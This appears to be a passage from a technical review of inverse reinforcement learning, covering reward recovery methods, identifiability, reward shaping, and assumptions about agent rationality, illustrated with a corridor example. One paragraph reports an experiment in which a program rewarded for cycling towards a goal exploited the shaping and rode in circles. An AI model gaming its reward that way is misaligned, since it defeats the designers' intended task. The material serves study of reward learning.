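Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20 and rises by 1 to 4 units in each period. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and a new engine costs 5. Each recording covers 100 periods for one bus. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered rewards. Rust's method had an advantage because the researchers supplied it with the true dynamics and the fact that costs rise linearly with mileage. SAmQ simplifies the problem by grouping similar states. IQ-Learn matches how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, but doesn't ensure that its value estimates are consistent over time.

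| Buses recorded | Rust's method | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119.18 | 46.45 |

The last two columns show how much the consistency requirement matters. Cloning uses the same log loss as GLADIUS, but that loss depends only on differences in $Q$ between actions, so it leaves the level of $Q$ undetermined.

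Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat a method that was given the dynamics. Kang and colleagues attribute this to averaging the error over the decisions in the data. In the run with 1,000 buses, 71 per cent of maintenance decisions came at a mileage of 1, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right. Only one decision came at a mileage of 8, and none at 9 or 10. At a mileage of 10, GLADIUS estimated the cost at 9.36 instead of 10, an error of 6.4 per cent, while Rust's method was off by 1.2 per cent. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a method estimates the cost the manager assigns to old engines.

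GLADIUS works well with large numbers of states. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant variables to each state, which made the states too numerous for any method that lists them, its error with 1,000 buses rose to 11.35 per cent.

Someone who only wants to copy the agent gains little or nothing from the extra work of recovering a reward. Kang and colleagues conclude from three simple control tasks that cloning is consistently better at imitation, although their results are closer than that suggests. In a lunar-landing game, GLADIUS earned 107 per cent of the expert's score after one demonstration, and cloning earned 103 per cent. After seven demonstrations, GLADIUS earned 101 per cent and cloning earned 106 per cent.

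The simulated manager follows the maximum entropy model exactly, which no real manager does, so field experiments are a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues, who fitted models of this type to a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

### Where untried actions would have led

The ten recorded walks from cell 3 to blue include no step to the left. GLADIUS handles this by assuming a maximum entropy agent, which takes every action occasionally, and it recovers rewards only for states that the agent reaches. But the better the agent, the longer the observer must wait to see a bad action. If going right is worth 7 more than going left, a maximum entropy agent will go left about once in 1,100 visits, and an agent that always takes its best option may never go left.

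Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study what an observer can still conclude in this situation. Instead of recovering one reward, they score any candidate reward $r$ by how far the agent falls short of the best possible total under it:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^E(r)$$

Here $J^E(r)$ is the agent's average total if $r$ is the true reward, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest average total any policy could earn. A score of 0 means the agent is behaving optimally for $r$. The observer can get $J^E$ from the agent's recordings, but $J^*$ depends on what would have happened if the agent had taken actions it never tried.

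Under the candidate reward "blue 8, red 10", with a penalty of 1 per step, the agent earned 8 − 3 = 5 on each walk. If a wall blocks the way to red, 5 is the best possible total and the score is 0. If the way is open, the best total is 10 − 3 = 7 and the score is 2. An observer who knows nothing about stepping left can't rule out that it leads straight to red, which would make the best total 10 − 1 = 9 and the score 4. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in such cases even infinitely many recordings don't determine the score. They propose reporting its lowest and highest possible values instead, which here are 0 and 4.

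They add a second data set, recorded from another policy in the same environment. That policy can perform poorly or serve different goals, as long as it covers more actions. Their algorithm estimates the dynamics from the second data set wherever that set has data. It then plans twice, first assuming that each untried action leads to the worst possible state and then that it leads to the best. Subtracting $J^E$ from the two totals gives the lowest and highest scores.

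If the second data set contains a few walks to red, both scores for the candidate "blue 8, red 10" become 2, and the observer can reject it. If the data set shows a wall, both scores become 0, and the observer can't reject it. The second data set shows which options the agent turned down, but it is not direct evidence of what the agent wants.

Without a second data set, even the true reward can look doubtful. The agent that values blue at 10 and red at 8 earns 7 per walk, but as far as the observer knows, a step left might have landed on blue at once and earned 9, so the highest score for the true reward is 2. For a deterministic agent, the only rewards certain to score 0 are ones that give its own action the highest immediate reward in every state it visits. Such rewards describe the agent's habits better than its goals. The observer can accept scores of up to 2 to include the true reward,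 but this also includes "blue 9, red 9".

How much data the observer needs depends on the rarest part of the second data set. To estimate the lowest and highest scores of every possible reward to within $\epsilon$, the main term in the number of runs is, leaving out logarithms,

$$\frac{H^4 S}{\epsilon^2 d_{\min}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $S$ the number of states, and $d_{\min}$ the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the second policy ever produces. If that combination turns up in one run in 100 instead of one in ten, the observer needs ten times as many runs. To judge a single candidate, the observer can replace $H^4S$ with $H^5$, which helps when there are many more states than steps. The guarantee covers only environments small enough to list every state.

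A second data set can also mislead, because it shows what would have happened if the agent had gone left, which may differ from what the agent expected. If the agent wrongly believed that a wall blocked the way to red, its walks to blue don't show whether it prefers blue, but an observer who sees the open route will conclude that it does. Economists call the assumption that an agent's beliefs match the true dynamics "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust warn that methods like GLADIUS, which never estimate the dynamics, rely on it too. An observer who is sure of the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs. For example, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

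### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics just add that token to the end. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is".

Most of the work that Sun and van der Schaar review uses IRL to infer what people want. Developers infer a reward from human demonstrations or judgements, then train a language model to maximise it. A reward that predicts those judgements well is evidence about the people who made them. To infer a trained model's goals, the observer has to treat the model as the observed agent.

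A language model is unusually easy to study. The observer knows exactly what text results from adding any token, including tokens the model never picks, so no second data set is needed. With access to the model's probabilities, the observer can also look up its policy for any text instead of estimating it from samples. GLADIUS would need only one network, and Kang and colleagues cite work on language models among their examples of deterministic dynamics.

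Although adding a token is trivial, finding the best policy for a candidate reward is still hard because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token answers.

The choice of anchor is a more basic difficulty. Ending the text is the obvious counterpart of giving up in the corridor, but the reward for ending depends on whether the text is any good, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Sun and van der Schaar describe the rewards in RL training of language models as sparse. An observer might therefore assume that only the finished answer earns a reward and every earlier token earns 0. With no discounting, the maximum entropy model then gives

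$$r(\text{answer}) = \ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + \text{constant}$$

If the model continues with "is blue" 60 per cent of the time and "is grey" 10 per cent of the time, the inferred reward for "is blue" is ln 6 = 1.79 higher. This fits the model perfectly, but it only restates which answers are likely. The model may produce "is blue" more often because the phrase was common in the text it first learned from, whether or not later training rewarded it. An observer who also has a copy of the model from before the later training can infer more, because a rise from 10 to 60 per cent is better evidence of what that training rewarded than a high probability alone.

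The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Sun and van der Schaar note that with $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer is worth the same whether it takes 300 tokens or 300,000, while a lower $\gamma$ favours short answers. If a model keeps its answers short, it might be discounting, or its reward might include a small penalty per token, and the observer has to assume one or the other.

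The dynamics are this simple only while the model generates all the text. Once a user replies or a search engine returns results, the next state depends on more than the model's last token, and the observer again needs recordings or a simulator to learn where each action leads.

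## How far behaviour narrows down the reward

More recordings reduce the random error in an estimated reward, but they can't distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. In the best case, the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and exactly how the agent chooses, including how noisy its choices are. Even then, many different rewards fit the behaviour seen in a single environment. If the observer is unsure how rational the agent is, even more rewards fit.

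### Moving reward between steps

Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent collects the potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving. Suppose cell 4 of the corridor has a potential of 5 and every other cell has 0, with no discounting. If blue is worth 10, the walk from cell 3 to blue earns:

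| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 | −1 | −6 |
| 5 to 6, reaching blue | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Every complete run from cell 3 has the same total under the shaped reward as under the original, including runs with detours. Runs that start in cell 4 all lose 5, so the same one is still best. Yet the shaped reward looks like that of an agent that likes cell 4 and dislikes leaving it.

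*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics, and that no other addition to a reward guarantees this. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the second result to cases where something is already known about the dynamics.

The bonus for entering a cell must be deducted when the agent leaves, or the agent may do best by collecting it repeatedly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment that rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away. The program rode in circles around its starting point. In the corridor, a bonus of 5 for entering cell 4 with no deduction for leaving would make each trip from cell 3 to cell 4 and back worth 3, so the agent would do best never to reach blue.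 For the same reason, the potential must be 0 where a run ends. A potential of 5 at blue would never be deducted, so it would raise the value of blue to 15.

### What noisy behaviour reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a maximum entropy agent in one environment. If the reward depends only on the state and action, every reward that produces the policy $\pi$ has the form

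$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ measures how noisy the agent is. The observer can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and each choice gives exactly one reward. Any two of these rewards differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

The corridor has five cells with two actions each, so the reward consists of ten numbers. The policy supplies only five independent numbers, because the probabilities of going left and right in a cell sum to one, so one unknown remains for each cell. The economists' anchor action, which Kang traces to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar, supplies the missing five.

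The remaining freedom can remove the goal from the reward altogether. For the agent that values blue at 10 and red at 2, the best possible totals from cells 1 to 5 are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the observer uses these totals as the potentials, every step right has a reward of 0 and every step left has a reward of −2, except the step into red, which has a reward of −4. This reward describes an agent that dislikes going left, and the observer could not tell that agent from one that wants blue, however many recordings they had from this corridor.

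Restricting the form of the reward helps narrow it down. Suppose the observer assumes that the reward consists of a value for blue, a value for red and one penalty for all steps. This rules out a potential in cell 4 alone, which would make the steps unequal. The only remaining ambiguity is that subtracting the same amount from both objects' values leaves the behaviour unchanged, so "blue 10, red 2" still produces the same behaviour as "blue −2, red −10". Every run ends at one of the two objects, so the agent cannot show that it dislikes both. Letting it give up for a known reward of 0 would resolve this.

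Many theorems on this subject establish that data identify a reward "up to a constant", meaning that adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change the agent's behaviour. This applies to tasks that never end, but the corridor task ends when the agent reaches an object. Adding 2 to each step there would turn the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, so the agent would put off reaching either object.

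### Perfect agents and unvisited cells

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its reward, because its choices show only which option is best. A noisy agent also reveals how much worse its other options are, since it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that any reward with the same best actions in every state fits a perfect agent's behaviour equally well, so the observer can't tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one.

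Trajectories give less information about the reward than a complete policy does. If recordings are unlimited, a noisy agent eventually visits every cell it can reach, so only the rewards in unreachable cells remain undetermined. A perfect agent that starts in cell 3 and always goes right never enters cells 0 to 2, so red could be worth −1,000 or 9 to it. Red could even be worth 20 if stepping left from cell 3 carried an extra penalty of at least 10.

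### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to predict the agent in the same environment, from the same starting points, does not need to resolve this ambiguity, because all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour lead to the same forecast there. Skalse and colleagues conclude that for most kinds of data the ambiguity is harmless when the aim is to compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data.

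The shaped reward can mislead an observer who treats it as an explanation, as with the supposed preference for cell 4, or who uses it under different dynamics. Suppose a new moving walkway makes a step right from cell 3 land in cell 5. The observer has recorded the shaped reward as a number for each cell and action: 4 for going right from cell 3, 4 for going left from cell 5, and −6 for going left from cell 4. With the walkway, those three steps form a loop with a total shaped reward of 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 per lap. The observer would predict that the agent circles forever, although the true reward for each lap is −3.

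This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' theorem, which attaches the potentials to the states the agent actually leaves and enters. Going straight from cell 3 to cell 5 would then bring no bonus, and a lap would have a total reward of −3, as it should. The table of cells and actions failed because it was based on the old destinations.

Letting the reward depend on the next state creates a different problem when the environment changes. On a slippery floor, a step right from cell 3 might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the agent where it was. An extra reward of 1 for success and −9 for slipping averages zero, so it doesn't affect behaviour and the observer can't rule it out. If the floor dries and every step succeeds, the same addition averages 1 per attempt. If half the steps fail, it averages −4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on the reward,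 any action whose effects have changed could have any average reward in the new environment.

### Swapping the objects

Seeing how the agent responds to a change of environment can also provide evidence. For example, swapping the objects distinguishes "wants blue" from "wants the right-hand end". Suppose the agent collects an object's reward just after arriving, as the run ends. Then "wants blue" gives a reward of 10 at the blue object, wherever it is, while "wants the right-hand end" gives 10 for moving right from cell 5, whichever object is at that end.

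In the original layout, these two rewards are shaped versions of each other. A potential of 10 at blue adds 10 to the step out of cell 5 and subtracts 10 when the agent collects its reward. Even a noisy agent would therefore behave identically under both.

After the swap, the step right from cell 5 leads to red, so the two rewards favour different ends. Suppose red is worth 2 to an agent that wants blue, and the left-hand end is worth 2 to an agent that wants the right-hand end. Starting from cell 3, the first agent earns 7 by going left and −1 by going right, while the second earns −1 by going left and 7 by going right. With a difference of 8, a maximum entropy agent is about 3,000 times as likely to go to the better end as to the other, so a single run after the swap would almost certainly show which of the two rewards the agent has.

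But the swap gives no information about cell 4. The steps between cells 1 and 5 work as they did before, so a potential of 5 in cell 4 still has no effect on behaviour. Runs with the walkway would rule out that potential, because the walkway changes where one of those steps leads.

### Two sufficiently different environments

In each environment, some shaping changes to the reward leave the agent's behaviour the same. Observing behaviour in two environments rules out all shaping changes except those that leave behaviour the same in both. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the agent in each is noisily optimal for the same reward. The environments may differ in their dynamics, how the agents discount the future, or both.

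Their condition is that two potentials, one for each environment, can change the reward in the same way in both only if the potentials are constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same condition by comparing shaped rewards. The swapped corridors fail this condition because they share the potential in cell 4.

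Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments and stack the blocks

$$\left(\,I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \quad I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\,\right)$$

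for all the actions into one matrix. With $n$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The rank counts how many of the $2n$ unknown values the behaviour pins down, and the one left over is the constant.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells where some moves went to a random neighbouring cell, 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. They could also recover it by keeping the dynamics fixed and changing only how much the agents discounted the future.

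If the observer has only estimated the dynamics, small errors can make the rank look complete when it isn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a safety margin. This value is close to zero when the two environments barely differ in some respect. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the estimated dynamics. Cao and colleagues add that a small value also magnifies errors in the estimated policies, so two nearly identical environments may identify the reward in theory but require an impractical amount of data.

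An observer can't fully identify some rewards, however many environments it sees the agent act in. Suppose the agent gets 3 extra units of reward on rainy days. It can't affect the weather, so its behaviour would never reveal this. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or a stock market.

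The reward doesn't always have to be fully identified to find optimal behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards fitted in two environments are guaranteed to give optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In one test, wind pushed the agent around a grid, and the wind's direction was part of the state. The reward was not identifiable, but watching agents under four wind patterns was enough to compute the right policy for a new one. In a model of a company's investments, knowing the three features that made up the reward was enough to identify it exactly, even though the state included productivity shocks outside the company's control.

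### Choosing the environments

An observer who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for it to vary in useful ways. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a program that chooses the environment for the agent's next demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent is noisily optimal with a known level of noise. The error grows in proportion to how far the agent departs from this description.

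Their method works as follows:

1. Record the agent in each environment in turn until the estimated reward is roughly right.
2. For each environment, calculate how much the agent's policy there would change if the reward changed in ways that the recordings have not yet settled.
3. Record the agent in the environment where this is greatest, update the estimate and return to step 2.

Villin and colleagues measure how much reward the agent would lose by following a policy based on the estimate, in whichever listed environment that policy does worst. They prove that after the first phase this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the first phase. In an environment outside the list, the agent may lose further reward, however many demonstrations there are, because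 of parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

In a test with 100 small mazes, the program needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that a program taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. This was the largest reported saving, but it came from a version that skipped the first phase, and the proof doesn't cover that version. The full method caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the non-goal cells.

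In another test, each method had 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments. The table shows the largest loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied set, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, while in the uneven set some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
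| Active choice, full method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied set, having several environments produced nearly all of the improvement, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered more in the uneven set, where cycling through the environments used many demonstrations on ones that gave much the same information. With only one environment, IRL did worse than cloning. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than copied policies therefore depends on having either varied demonstrations or a good restriction on the reward. Each environment had only 20 states, so the size of the savings in realistic problems is unknown.

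### An onlooker has to take the variety there is

An onlooker can't ask for a swap or a walkway. In BIB's preference task, for example, the swap comes only after the onlooker has had to form an expectation. But recordings may contain useful changes that nobody arranged for the onlooker. Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent adapting to a changing environment can replace two agents in different environments, which suits economics, where conditions change all the time. If the recordings show different agents, the onlooker must assume they all want the same thing. An onlooker who knows the dynamics before and after a change can use the rank calculation to check whether the change was enough.

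Deadlines can also help identify the reward. When only one step is left, an agent's choice reflects only what it wants immediately, while its earlier choices also reflect what it expects to gain later. Cao and colleagues prove that recordings of an agent acting under a deadline can identify an unchanging reward up to a constant from a single environment, if the agent's possible routes are varied enough and it can reach every state after the same number of steps. The second condition fails on a ring of six numbered cells where the agent has to move at every step, because the agent alternates between odd- and even-numbered cells.

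If the recordings contain no such changes, the observer has to choose among the rewards that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) chooses the reward that changes least often over time, or the one that needs the fewest features. This makes sense if the agent's real preferences are simple, but the observer can't confirm that from the recordings.

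Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider what to do without any such assumption. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits often works badly in a new environment, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit, chosen so that it favours no policy before the observer has seen any behaviour. Averaging is a reasonable hedge, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the onlooker gives equal weight to "10 for blue" and "10 for the right-hand end", the average gives a reward of 5 for each. After the swap, both ends of the corridor have a reward of 5, so the onlooker can't predict which way the agent will turn.

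## Choosing an assumption about how goals produce actions

The identifiability results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses its actions, which is rarely true. Every method that infers a goal needs a rule connecting goals to actions, and the same recording can support opposite conclusions under different rules. Behaviour cloning does not need such a rule because it does not infer a goal.

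Suppose an agent starts in cell 2 of the corridor, two steps from red and four from blue, and walks to red. Each step lowers its total reward by 1.

| Assumption about the agent | What follows from the walk to red |
|---|---|
| Optimal: always takes its best option | Blue is worth at most 2 more than red |
| Noisy: usually takes the better option | Blue is probably not worth much more than red, but no values are impossible |
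| Short-sighted: looks only two steps ahead | Nothing about blue, which the agent never considered |
| Mistaken: thinks the objects are the other way round | Red is worth at most 2 more than blue |

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares families of imitation and reward learning methods by which of an agent's limitations they can represent, such as random actions or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Almost all of the methods assume an ideal or nearly ideal agent.

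### Noise and the rationality parameter

The assumption of an optimal agent breaks down as soon as the agent is inconsistent. If it goes right from cell 3 nine times and left once, the only rewards that fit make both directions equally good. The Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

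Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the long-run value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. (The maximum entropy model has the same form, but its $Q$ allows for the agent's own future noise.)

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume the agent chooses a direction at the start of a run and keeps to it. With blue worth 10 and red 8, going right from cell 3 earns 2 more than going left. The agent goes right half the time if $\beta$ is 0, 88.1 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 99.8 per cent if $\beta$ is 3. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that favours its worse options.

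Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. An observer who assumes the wrong positive $\beta$ therefore recovers a reward that is the wrong size but still ranks all policies correctly. This holds only if the observer can rescale the whole reward. Suppose the observer fixes the step penalty at 1 and assumes $\beta = 2$ for an agent whose $\beta$ is 1. From runs that start in cell 3, this observer concludes that blue is worth only 1 more than red. The observer then predicts that the agent will go right from cell 1 in 0.2 per cent of runs, when it actually does so in 11.9 per cent.

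### Systematic mistakes

Boltzmann noise models random mistakes, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Human irrationality* (2021) examines a simulated agent that sees at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond that range. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent concludes that the small reward can't be much less valuable than the large one. Across random environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann agent impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew which bias the agent had, the bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

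Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she can work or relax. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

Two programs tried to infer from Alice's choices how much she valued finishing. One modeled her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, its estimate returned to about where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The other program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives disproportionate weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never assigned a high probability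 to Alice not caring about finishing.

### Missing information and false beliefs

An agent can also plan well from wrong information. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew this will infer that they like walking. In the corridor, if someone swaps the objects while the agent isn't looking, it may walk right from cell 3, as it always has, and end at red. An observer who saw the swap and assumes the agent knew about it will conclude that it wants red. If the agent goes left on the next run, after seeing where red is, a false belief better explains the earlier move.

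Long-term plans cause a similar problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that infers the real goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily score lower, so predictive accuracy may favour the wrong explanation. Short recordings, such as those websites hold of many users, make this worse because two people doing different things may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

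Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to recover the false beliefs themselves. Their method assumes that a person acts almost optimally given what they believe about the dynamics:

1. Record the person doing several tasks whose rewards the observer knows.
2. Find the dynamics under which those actions would have been nearly optimal.
3. Use these believed dynamics, in place of the real ones, to infer the person's reward in new tasks.

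One task is not enough for step 2, because a person who believed that every action led straight to the goal might take any action.

In a simulated grid with a misinformed user, standard IRL failed to learn the reward, while IRL with the recovered beliefs succeeded. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without any known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than the three-step method.

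Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics that best explained their actions were slower than the real game's. The researchers used these dynamics to infer where each player expected the spacecraft to go next, and had the computer choose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

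This is good evidence that the recovered beliefs were useful, but nobody could check them against the players' actual beliefs. The assisted craft also flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which may by itself have made the game easier.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't identify an agent's goals by considering every possible explanation of its behavior and picking the simplest one that fits. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and any reward fits any policy if the planner is odd enough.

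Three explanations of the corridor agent illustrate the problem:

- It wants blue, with blue worth 10, red 8 and $\beta = 1$. It goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.881.
- It wants red, with red worth 10, blue 8 and $\beta = -1$. Going right is now the worse option by 2, and the agent favours worse options, so it again goes right with probability 0.881.
- It has a habit of going right 88.1 per cent of the time and wants nothing.

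Swapping the objects distinguishes a habit of going right from wanting blue, since an agent that wants blue would now go right only 11.9 per cent of the time. But the perverse agent that wants red would too, so the swap can't separate those two. Runs from cell 1 could, because both agents dislike walking but only the one that wants blue acts on that dislike. The observer can make the perverse explanation fit those runs as well by reversing the sign of every number in the original reward, which makes blue worth −10, red −8 and each step +1. This agent prefers red, enjoys walking and has a $\beta$ of −1, and it behaves exactly like the agent that wants blue from every starting cell and in every layout.

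Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

Other absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. For an agent that always goes right, one has a reward of zero and a planner that goes right whatever the reward is. Another has a reward of 1 for each step right and a planner that takes whatever pays most immediately. The argument that these are simple has three steps:

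1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of the policy into either of the absurd explanations.
3. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The argument looks sound for any ordinary language.

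Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

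If the observer knows the agent's policy in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, this ambiguity again does not affect predictions of the agent's actions. But it matters to someone who wants to know the agent's goals, perhaps in order to help it.

### Ways to add what behaviour leaves out

The simplest reply is to assume that $\beta$ is positive. Hardly anyone would object, but the assumption doesn't come from the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it expresses a view about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

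A positive $\beta$ rules out the perverse agent but doesn't identify particular biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Noisy rationality gives no reason to prefer the first explanation.

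Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, so the observer cannot invent a new bias for each one. As they point out, this assumption does not rule out the reversed reward, so each of their two versions adds another. In one, the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the other rewards. In the other, the observer assumes that the agent is close to optimal and, starting from that assumption, learns the planner and the rewards together.

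In tests on simulated agents in a grid, including short-sighted, overconfident and procrastinating ones, learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the planner had to be a neural network that could be adjusted gradually, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better overall. This result reflects the limits of the networks available in 2019 as much as those of the idea, so it may not hold for better networks.

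An observer can also look for evidence beyond the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet either to win money or to lose it to an opponent she wants to flatter. If she were a program, her code might show whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if the observer can tell what the variables in the code stand for, which is much harder with a brain.

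Speech is easier to obtain. If the agent says "I want the blue one", most observers would drop the theory that it wants the red one. But speaking is formally just another action, and a perverse agent might say the opposite of what it wants. The statement helps because the observer assumes that people usually tell the truth about their goals, which is often easier to defend than an assumption about how they plan.

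### How much a wrong assumption costs

Nobody will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the optimality assumption is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model, even when it is wrong, still identifies which policies are best for the agent, provided that the agent takes every action occasionally and its best actions most often, but it doesn't necessarily rank the other policies correctly. For instance, if an agent takes the better direction 60 per cent of the time however much is at stake, an observer using the Boltzmann model will learn which direction is better but misjudge by how much.

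Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they are exact opposites. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, no common model of behaviour can guarantee an error below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one.

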